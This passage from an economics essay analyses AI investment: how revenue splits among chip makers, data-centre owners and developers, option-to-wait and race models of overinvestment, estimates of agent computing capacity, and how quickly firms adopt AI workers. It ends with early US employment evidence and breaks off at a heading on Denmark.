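The money customers pay for AI passes through several companies, which face different risks. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, almost 60% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most of that went to the owners of data centres, who spend about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus on computing equipment. Most of the money spent on AI chips goes to Nvidia, which has relatively high profit margins, as Epoch AI notes.

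Chip makers have earned the most so far. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates that worldwide sales of AI chips were about $180 billion in 2025. By the same rough estimates, AI cloud services brought in $27 billion, access to models $20 billion, AI applications $19 billion, and tools for building AI systems $6 billion, so chip sales were two and a half times the other four combined.

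The money for those chips came largely from investors and the hyperscalers' other businesses, so Nvidia's profits don't show that AI is paying for itself. A chip maker gets its money on delivery. If AI revenue then falls short of expectations, the chip maker loses future orders, but the buyer bears the loss on chips already installed.

A data-centre owner sells time on chips, so rent can fall much less than the price of AI work. If that price fell 13-fold but better software let each chip do ten times as much work, the chip would still earn 10/13, or 77%, of what it earned before. Owners also have many other uses for their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. The main danger for owners is a glut, because computing from one data centre is a fairly close substitute for computing from another.

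Developers could gain the most from a large technical lead, but they also have the least protection if prices fall. If rivals forced Anthropic to cut its prices, it would still owe payments on computing contracts it can't cancel. Data-centre owners benefit from such contracts only while the developer can pay. Some also own part of the developer, so they could share in its profits but also lose money on their investment if it fails. Amazon, for example, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

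### Rental prices and income shares

The rental price of AI capital and its share of income could help show who is gaining. The rental price is what a user pays for a fixed amount of AI services over a period. The income share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of the software, data and computing equipment that provide those services.

In a competitive market, the rental price should equal the user cost. If rents stay well above that, owners are profiting from scarcity or market power. If rents fall below it, owners aren't recovering their investment, even if their data centres are full.

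A falling rental price helps customers, but owners may gain too if customers buy enough extra AI. With wages unchanged, Bontadini and colleagues' basic model implies

new ratio of AI income to labour income = old ratio × (old rental price / new rental price)^(σ − 1)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. The table shows what happens to this ratio when AI gets cheaper.

| Elasticity | Rental price halves | Rental price falls tenfold |
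|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times |

When AI gets cheaper, its owners' share of income shrinks if AI can't easily replace people and grows if it can, even as prices collapse. Human-level AI should replace people more easily than today's tools do, at least in the jobs it can do. This is the best reason to think its owners could prosper in a competitive market.

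Past technology doesn't fit that pattern. Using data on nine industries in 12 countries from 1998 to 2019, Bontadini and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.39 between software and all other inputs. For a broader group that includes computers and communications equipment, it was 0.82. The data predate AI that can work without a human operator.

In the United States, software's share of income has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the rise up to 2024 was in the industries that produce software, with only a modest increase elsewhere. Part of this pattern comes from how statisticians record cloud services. When an insurer rents AI from a cloud company, they count the payment as an ordinary expense for the insurer and as income for the cloud company. Bontadini and colleagues adjusted the figures to show where firms use the technology, which narrowed the gap between the industries. The unadjusted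 figures are more useful for showing who receives the income.

Neither measure is the same as profit. AI capital's income includes the money needed to replace ageing chips, so its share could rise while investors still earned a poor return. Official US statistics also miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, because Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies make them.

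## When it makes sense to invest before AI reaches human-level work

A firm can correctly predict how good AI will become and how much of the value the firm will keep, and still go bankrupt if it builds computing capacity a year too early. Dario Amodei explained this danger in *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power.

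### Amodei's trillion-dollar example

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at the start of 2026 it was running at about $10 billion a year. Two more years at that pace would take it to $1 trillion. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order computing capacity long before it knew whether the revenue would come. Amodei imagined committing to $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027, and said the company would go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion.

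The table shows how little has to go wrong. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Revenue growth | Start of 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 8.9 times a year | 10 | 89 | 800 | 200 |
| 5 times a year | 10 | 50 | 250 | 750 |
| 10 times a year, starting a year late | 10 | 10 | 100 | 900 |

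Even with almost ninefold growth, which would be extraordinary, the company would owe $200 billion a year more than it took in. That shortfall is more than all the cash, short-term investments and credit Anthropic had in September 2026. Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter ran at $68 billion a year, ahead of the tenfold path. But its latest growth of 47% a quarter compounds to about 4.7 times a year, slightly below the fivefold case.

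Amodei therefore preferred to buy enough computing to serve hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, even at the risk of turning customers away. Patel objected that such caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei replied that he expected trillions in revenue before 2030, even allowing for slow adoption, and that the industry was building enough computing for that. By his rough figures, the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and roughly tripling that amount each year. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, this would cost several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

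So an investment can be sensible for the industry as a whole but reckless for a single company. The risk also varies by company. Amazon or Alphabet could cover the losses from a mistake with other income, while a developer that depends on AI sales, or a project funded mostly by debt, might run out of money before the investment paid off.

### The option to wait

Amodei's example is about ruin, but waiting can be the better choice even for a firm that could survive a loss. Say a data centre costs 100. There is a 0.3 probability that demand will be strong and the data centre will return 250 in present value. Otherwise it will return 40. The average return is

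0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 40 = 103

Building now has a net present value of 3, so by the usual test the firm should go ahead.

But if the firm will know in a year whether demand is strong, it could wait and build only if it is. At a discount rate of 10%, that plan is worth

0.3 × (250 − 100)/1.1 ≈ 41

Waiting is much better because the firm avoids a 70% chance of losing 60. Economists call this the option to wait. A positive net present value doesn't justify building now when waiting is worth more.

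The calculation assumes that a late entrant can still earn 250, but it will earn less if rivals have already taken the best customers. The table shows what waiting is worth as the late entrant's return falls, and the minimum probability of strong demand at which building now is better.

| Late entrant's return if demand is strong | Value of waiting | Probability of strong demand needed to build now |
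|---|---|---|
| 250 | 41 | 81% |
| 200 | 27 | 50% |
| 150 | 14 | 36% |
| 111 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 0 | 29% |

With the original 30% chance, the firm should build now only if being late would cut its return below 111. Two firms with the same AI forecast could therefore make opposite decisions if one would lose more by being late.

It is hard to judge how much AI developers lose by being late. A developer loses a lot by releasing a particular model late, because prices fall so fast that one who matches a new capability a year later can charge very little for it. But entering the business late may not do much harm, since customers switch models often and a latecomer with a better one can still win them.

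Data centre owners have an extra reason to wait, because next year's chips will be better. If the same computing cost 100 now and 80 in a year, waiting would be more profitable than building now, even if entering late meant earning only 95.

### What a firm gains by building early

The main argument against waiting to see whether AI reaches human-level work is that the answer may come too late to act on. If AI that could do whole jobs appeared in January 2029, a firm that started building a data centre then might open it in 2030 or 2031. In the meantime, firms that already had computing capacity could charge high prices for it.

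However, a firm doesn't have to buy everything at once. In Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, buildings and power make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus, and they take the longest. A firm could spend 30 on them now and decide about the other 70, for the chips, in a year. If demand was weak it would skip the chips and sell the site for, say, 12. Assuming the chips arrived soon enough to earn the full 250, the plan would be worth

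−30 + (0.3 × (250 − 70) + 0.7 × 12)/1.1 ≈ 27

That is nine times the value of building everything now, and more than waiting is worth unless a late entrant could earn about 198 or more. This is a good argument for securing land and grid connections early, but a much weaker one for installing chips early, because they will be old when the breakthrough comes.

Early investment also brings in revenue. Amodei pointed out that a developer using all its computing for training would have no customers, so it couldn't raise the money for next year's computing. Before paying for the next, larger step, a developer can learn from its sales whether customers want better AI.

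In one of Amodei's simplified examples, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But in the year of those sales, the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion. Amodei expects training costs to level off eventually, which would leave the companies profitable. Patel replied that a developer who stopped training new models would lose its margins within months. Both points seem right, and together they mean that current revenue justifies training the next model only if that model also sells.

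Early investment is also safer when the equipment has other uses. Developers can move chips between research and serving customers. In another of Amodei's examples, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing and plans to use half for research and half for serving customers. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. If demand came to only $90 billion, the company would need just $30 billion of computing to serve customers. It could use the other $70 billion to train a stronger model, but it would lose $10 billion that year. Amodei also noted that each extra dollar spent on training improves a model less than the previous dollar did.

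If other uses raised the return under weak demand from 40 to 70 for the data centre that costs 100, building now would be worth 24 instead of 3. Waiting would then be better only if a late entrant could earn more than 188. Having other uses protects a firm best when it alone has misjudged its sales. If the whole industry has built too much, there may be few buyers for the spare computing.

### How much the world should invest

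Potlogea and Ho used Epoch AI's GATE model to estimate how much the world as a whole should invest before AI can do most work. Their estimate for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. The five largest American spenders are investing less than 1% of world output in 2026.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), investment pays for chips and for research that makes chips and software more efficient. AI trained with more computing power can do a larger share of tasks, and the remaining computing power runs "digital workers" that do them. Their output adds to the economy, which can then invest more. An imaginary social planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time.

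The best level of investment is so high because workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year. If $25 trillion of spending brought full automation forward by one year, and machines then did all that work cheaply, the gain might be twice the cost. Most of the spending comes years before the benefit, so in this model it makes sense to invest heavily in AI that can't yet replace workers.

Potlogea and Ho were puzzled by the gap between this result and actual spending. They tried having the planner assume a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and value research less because others share its benefits. The best level of investment fell only to about 15% of world output.

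These adjustments don't make the planner much like a company. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that the planner finds out how far automation can go only by training larger models. The planner learns nothing by waiting, whereas a company can wait and see what its rivals' larger models can do. Even with the research adjustment, the planner still counts the full value of what data centres produce, while a company can count only what customers pay. A company that expected to keep a tenth of a $50 trillion gain couldn't justify spending more than $5 trillion.

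In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of AI development, but noted that a planner's choices don't show what competing firms would do. He also criticised the assumption that AI and people always complement each other to the same degree, since AI that now assists experts might later supervise or replace them. The model also leaves out possible harms such as political instability or losing control of weapons. Golub wrote that slower development might be better for society if those harms are large enough.

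GATE is therefore evidence that early investment could be worth a great deal to the world if enough computing eventually automates all work, but it is weak evidence that today's investors will get their money back.

### Why races cause overinvestment

Golub also mentioned that firms in a winner-take-all market might invest too much to claim monopoly profits later. The option to wait helps explain why. If two firms are each deciding whether to build the data centre in the earlier example, and both wait, each can expect a gain of 41. But if only one waits, the firm that builds first might earn 400 under strong demand, because it would have the market to itself for a year, and its late rival might earn only 105. The table shows one firm's expected gain.

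| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds now | 3 | 48 |
| Firm waits | 1 | 41 |

Each firm does better by building now, whatever the other does. So both build and gain 3 each, although each would have gained 41 if both had waited.

Races affect the amount of spending as well as its timing. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If both spend 10, each has an even chance and an average net gain of 40. A firm that raises its spending to 20 has a two-thirds chance and an average net gain of about 47, so its rival has a reason to spend more too. This continues until both spend 25, when neither can gain by changing its spending. Their chances are even again, but each firm's average net gain has fallen from 40 to 25. With five such firms, total spending would reach 80.

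Economists, including Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, have studied this problem in patent races. A firm that finishes a month before its rival can win the whole patent, while society gains only a month's earlier use of the invention. The firm may therefore spend far more to finish first than that extra month is worth to society.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, applies a model of such races to AI, using company accounts and published deals. It estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. If demand is less elastic, so that customers buy little more when prices fall and new capacity mostly takes sales from existing capacity, the estimate rises to about three times. If these ratios applied to the nearly $800 billion that the five largest firms are spending in 2026, the efficient amount would be roughly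 $530 billion at the lower ratio or $270 billion at the higher one.

The paper also finds that larger booms end in deeper busts. AI hardware is specialised, so firms that have to sell it in a downturn get low prices, and those with more debt lose more. Only a large gain in AI's productivity can sustain the boom.

The estimate depends on a few firms ending up with most of the market. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) supports that assumption with a model in which small early leads can grow into dominance and companies that stop innovating lose value quickly. But Amodei expects three or four AI developers to survive, much as in cloud computing, with models different enough for all of them to earn a profit. If he is right, the second-place firm would still make money, and firms would have less reason to overspend.

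### Deadlines and safety

A firm that has to reach some capability by a certain date has a reason not to pause for safety. Suppose a developer has enough money for 18 months and its next model will take 15. In month 14, it discovers a dangerous flaw that would take six months to fix. If it tries to fix the flaw, it will run out of money before it finishes, and its owners will probably lose everything. If it releases the model anyway, the owners may do very well, and much of any harm would fall on other people.

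In February 2026, Amodei called the pressure to survive economically while keeping Anthropic's values "just incredible". He has also said that if the company sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*).

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. He models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common limit on research. In the main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75% with racing and about 4% with the common limit.

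Those probabilities are assumed or derived from assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. Gan also sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes the labs race at the assumed speed. The finding that competition causes most of the racing therefore depends on that speed being right. A more useful result is that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

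Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 is some evidence that commercial pressure doesn't rule out pauses. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident forced the decision. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

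The delay had a cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. If half of that was for training, as in Amodei's simplified example, six weeks of training computing cost about $2.3 billion. But much of it need not be wasted, because smaller research projects or paying customers could use the chips.

Anthropic was also in an unusually good position to wait, because it had one of the best models available and had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. Investors did not seem alarmed, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A developer with less cash and a weaker model might find a six-week wait much harder.

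Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research would continue with the previous model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The delay therefore shows that a leading developer can give up some time, but it doesn't show that the developer could give up as much as safety might require.

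In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. This fits Gan's finding about common rules. But the agreement that six leading AI and chip companies signed with the White House that September provides for safety audits and sets no limit on speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies regulate themselves while they compete for market share and investors' money.

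Under a binding rule, firms would lose less by waiting, because no competitor could get ahead by refusing to wait. But they would still owe rent, interest and payments for computing on the same dates. The firms that had bet most heavily on an early breakthrough would therefore have the strongest financial reason to oppose the rule.

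## How quickly firms could put AI workers to use

Even if AI matched human workers tomorrow, the firms that built data centres for it would earn nothing extra until customers put it to work. That could take time, because there might not be enough computing power to run the AI workers, or employers might not be ready to use them.

### From memory chips to agents

Epoch AI's estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once starts from memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that sits beside the processor, and its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the calculation:

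agents = (memory shipped / memory per chip) × agents per chip

They took projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 and calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory could equip. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run, counting one continuous session of a model as one agent. A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of this memory. For example, 10 billion gigabytes would equip about 35 million chips, which could run about 70 million agents at two per chip.

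The number of agents per chip is hard to estimate because it depends on how much text each agent has to process at once. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token, but a single read can serve many sessions. Each session also needs its own working memory, which grows with the length of the documents, code or messages the agent is using.

The amount of text that AI chips can produce depends heavily on the length of the input. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what the world's stock of Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. The estimate is 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million a second with 128,000 tokens of input, which is more like an agent's work.

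The number of agents depends just as much on the choice of model. According to Stewart, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a cheap model may fail at work that an expensive one can do, so employers can't choose a model based only on how many agents it allows.

### What an hour of agent work costs

Li and Bye also estimate that if 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, as it is for the number of Fable 5 agents, so the two ranges probably cover the same agents. In that case, 6 to 12 million agents would be running all year, and customers would pay about $50 an hour for each.

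An employee who costs $100,000 a year and works 2,000 hours also costs $50 an hour. But an agent can do far more work in an hour. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a coding task that takes an engineer an hour costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer.

Failed attempts and checking narrow the gap. Suppose an agent at $50 an hour takes 12 minutes over a task that would take a person an hour, so each attempt costs $10. A person then spends 12 minutes checking the result, which costs another $10. If half the attempts succeed, the firm needs two on average and pays $40 for work that an employee would have done for $50. If 90% succeed, it pays about $22. Making the computing free would save only slightly more than that: at a 50% success rate, the checking alone would still cost $20. (All this assumes that the checker catches every failure and that the agent can simply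 try again.)

### Why a running agent is not a replaced worker

The largest headline figures convert AI agents into full-time workers by counting the hours they can work. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that runs nonstop supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. At that rate, 171 million agents supply the hours of about 720 million full-time workers. But a customer-service agent gets few calls at four in the morning. If work arrived only during office hours, each agent would supply the hours of one employee.

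Much of the hardware will also be used for other work, such as training new models and answering chatbot questions. If 20% of it ran agents for paying customers, as in the revenue estimate, it could support 7 to 34 million of them. That is well below the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, though agents could make up the difference by working nights or working faster than people.

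Some agents will do work that nobody was paid to do before. A firm that could never afford to have every contract reviewed might assign 50 agents to the task without replacing any of its lawyers. Other agents check or criticise other agents' work, so one job can occupy several of them. An agent can replace a worker only if it can do the whole job, and none of the models that Epoch AI tested in November met its employee standard.

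The supply of agents could also exceed demand. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, far less than the $2.6–5.3 trillion the developers could earn from their chips at current prices. One reader objected that those prices won't last. If prices fell by 47% a quarter, the average rate Epoch AI has estimated, the same work would sell for only $110–220 billion by then. Developers will have better models to sell at higher prices, but the $2.6–5.3 trillion measures what the hardware could do and isn't a revenue forecast.

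### How fast capacity is growing

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The estimate combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could run about 77% more agent work than a year before. One likely reason is that newer chips move data to and from memory much faster, which long agent sessions depend on.

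For now, demand seems to be growing faster still. In a May 2026 article on a possible computing shortage, Epoch AI projected that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use was growing about tenfold. It also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta, or as heavily as Apple allows some of its engineers to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At the end of 2025 the newest chips could supply only 500 million a second for the longest requests, so software engineers alone might have used up all of that.

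These token counts mix cheap models with expensive ones, and Epoch AI considers the comparison very uncertain. If it is roughly right, though, the first AI workers would compete for computing power with people already using AI as a tool, which would keep the price of AI workers up.

A shortage of computing probably wouldn't last for decades. Suppose there was enough for 20 million worker-equivalents when AI first met the standard. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would match the 159 million jobs on US payrolls in about 16 months. At 2.6-fold, it would take a little over two years. But it could easily take several years, because the chips have to serve the rest of the world too, and the first AI that can do whole jobs may need more computing than today's agents. New data centres also take time to open after the chips are ready.

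### From trial to replacement

After an employer hears that an AI can do a job, it has a lot to do before it can employ fewer people. For example, an insurance company might want AI to handle claims. The table gives invented but plausible times for this preparation, in months, first if people do all of it and then if AI does the technical part.

| Stage | What the insurer has to do | People prepare | AI does the technical part |
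|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Test the AI on old claims and compare its decisions with those of staff | 4 | 2 |
| Integration | Connect it to customer records, payments and email, with the right permissions | 9 | 2 |
| Redesign | Decide who handles appeals, who checks the AI and what managers now do | 12 | 8 |
| Liability and regulation | Settle who answers for a wrongly refused claim, and satisfy the regulator | 6 | 5 |
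| Staffing | Stop hiring, move people to other work or dismiss them | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | 43 | 29 |

AI cuts integration time by more than three quarters, but total time by only a third. The totals with and without AI are both somewhat high, because a firm can work on several stages at once. Still, very capable AI would shorten some stages more than others, because some of the time is spent waiting for other people to agree.

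Connecting AI to existing systems is a common obstacle today. In a July 2026 Google Cloud survey reported by the news site Forkast, 83% of more than 1,400 senior technology managers said their existing infrastructure could not support regular use of AI agents. Google sells such infrastructure, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is believable because many firms keep their records in old systems that outside software cannot easily reach.

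In his February interview with Patel, Amodei described how customers adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Any developer can start using it almost at once, but large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups because the purchase has to pass legal, security and compliance checks and somebody has to set it up for all the staff. An old program that inspects code before release may also need rewriting, which the AI can do once a person notices the need and asks.

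Reducing staff can be the slowest stage, even in a firm that is sure it needs fewer people. If 15% of an insurer's claims staff leave each year and it halves the department by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone, that takes more than four years. A call centre that loses 40% of its staff each year would need about 16 months to halve its workforce the same way.

Amodei also pointed out that using AI heavily is far from replacing workers with it. In 2025 he predicted that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, which he says has happened at Anthropic and some other firms. Many people took this to mean that firms would need 90% fewer software engineers. He says that AI would first write all the code, then do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then do all of today's tasks. Even then, engineers might move on to managing the AI's work, though he does expect demand for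 them to fall by 90% eventually.

### Electric motors and telephone operators

Past technologies spent decades in these stages. The best-known case is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the factories' mechanical power. Their share reached about half by 1920 and about 80% by 1930.

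In the old steam-powered factories, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings. But that usually meant building a new factory, and an owner whose steam engine still ran well had little reason to do so.

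Telephone switching is a closer parallel to replacing workers, because the machine did the operator's main task. Inventors had automatic switching by the late 1880s, and the first commercial exchange to use it opened in 1892. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, began converting its exchanges only around 1919. It had automated more than half of the network by 1940 and didn't finish until 1978.

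The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross looked for the reasons in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021). Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and nearly every other part of the business had developed around them. The company had to adapt both the technology and itself before automation could begin. After that, automatic exchanges paid for themselves only in large cities until costs fell and smaller markets grew.

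The change to automatic switching was slow across the country but sudden in each city, since a telephone exchange could switch over in a single night. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs, and that ten years later the people who had held them were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work.

### How fast generative AI has spread

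People have taken up generative AI much faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that about 55% of American adults under 65 were using it in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached about 20% three years after the IBM PC went on sale, and the internet about 30% three years after it opened to commercial traffic. The comparison favors AI a little, because new users needed only a web browser, while the first users of personal computers had to buy the machine.

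Use can spread very fast where individuals decide for themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics papers posted online that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit it, and only 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial part of the research. Inside OpenAI, where there are few obstacles to adoption, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

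But the number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The figures for electrification measure electricity's share of the power factories used, and the nearest equivalent for AI is its share of working time. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. By that rough measure, AI's share in early 2026 was about the same as that of electric motors in 1900, though AI took just over three years to reach it, compared with about 18 for electricity. If AI then spread five times as fast as electric motors did, it would go from 5% to 80% in six years.

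### Whether an AI worker needs a new kind of firm

Patel suspects that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that AI isn't good enough yet. He argued to Amodei that employers hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, because people are useful. An AI should be much easier to bring in. It can read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies. The employer also avoids the risk of a bad hire by adding copies of a model it has already tested. On this view, an AI that could do the job would spread quickly.

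Amodei agrees that people use slow adoption as an excuse, but thinks the delay is real. He says that models' capabilities are growing fast and exponentially, and that their spread through the economy is too, a little behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. His main evidence is Anthropic's own revenue. This is useful evidence of people's willingness to pay for AI tools, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over jobs, because a firm can buy a tool without deciding what to do with its staff.

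Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on the delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI that could do whole jobs would no longer have that gap, but their argument about organisations would still apply to it.

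Electrification helps to show what they disagree about. A firm that fills an accountant's empty post with an AI accountant, with the same inbox and the same manager, is like the early factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. It can skip most of the redesign, which is Patel's point, but its gain is limited to roughly the accountant's pay. The firm might gain more by closing its accounts every hour instead of every month and letting managers act on them, but it would then have to change how it makes decisions. So firms could put the first AI workers to use quickly but wait years for most of the extra output.

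Hiring is also an imperfect analogy because employers know roughly what to expect from people, and the law has long-settled rules for harm done by employees. Employers also count on employees making different mistakes. If one claims handler misreads a policy, the mistake affects that person's claims, but if an AI misreads it, every copy may make the same mistake at once. A firm that tests one copy learns about all the others, but it also has good reason to test that copy far more carefully than it would interview a person.

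AI could spread without existing firms changing, if new firms replace them. An insurer founded around AI would have no old systems to connect and no claims department to shrink, but customers would take time to switch to it. If it began with 1% of the market and doubled its share every year, it would have more than half the market in about six years. That would be extremely fast for insurance, but long compared with the planned life of AI chips.

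### Evidence that would separate these views

The slow replacement of workers so far is weak evidence about how quickly firms would adopt AI that matched human workers. AI doesn't yet match human performance in most jobs, so both sides would expect replacement to be slow at this stage.

It would be most useful to compare new and old firms doing the same work with the same AI. If new firms ran whole departments on AI while established ones still employed people, the obstacle would be organisational. If new firms also kept hiring people for those departments, even without that obstacle, the AI probably couldn't do the job. AI companies offer an early version of this test, since they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. But their work is unusual, and they are growing so fast that they may hire more people anyway.

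Another useful measure is how long large companies take to adopt AI after start-ups do. Amodei puts this delay at many months for coding tools. If it stayed that short for AI that handles payments or medical records, his view would look right. If it grew to five or ten years as AI moved into such work, and start-ups were using the AI successfully in the meantime, Kapoor and his colleagues would have the better case.

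A third kind of evidence is how firms respond just after a big improvement in AI. If AI's ability is what limits its use, the hours of work firms give to AI should jump within months of a better model, in old and new firms alike. If organisation is the obstacle, the jump should be small at first and grow as firms rearrange their work. The software company that told its engineers to double their output fits the second pattern, because its gain started small and grew over ten months. But the models also improved a great deal in that time. To separate the two causes, a firm would have to keep some teams on the old model while they kept learning to use it.

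## What employment data show about substitution so far

AI has not yet caused widespread job losses in the United States, and a study of Denmark up to the end of 2024 found none there either. But young Americans are finding fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence, using data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Its first results came out in August 2025 and were updated a year later. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could help with or do, and measures changes since November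 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have gone from 100 young workers to 110, when in fact they went to 89. The shortfall is

(110 − 89)/110 ≈ 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group.

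The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. The decline was steeper in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them than where they mostly work alongside it. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper (Tucker 2026), compares industries within each state. In the fifth most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of fewer hires. However, hiring dropped immediately, which is odd if AI was taking over work, because few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT within months. Some managers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or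 something else may have changed at the same time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

### Firms that adopted AI in Denmark

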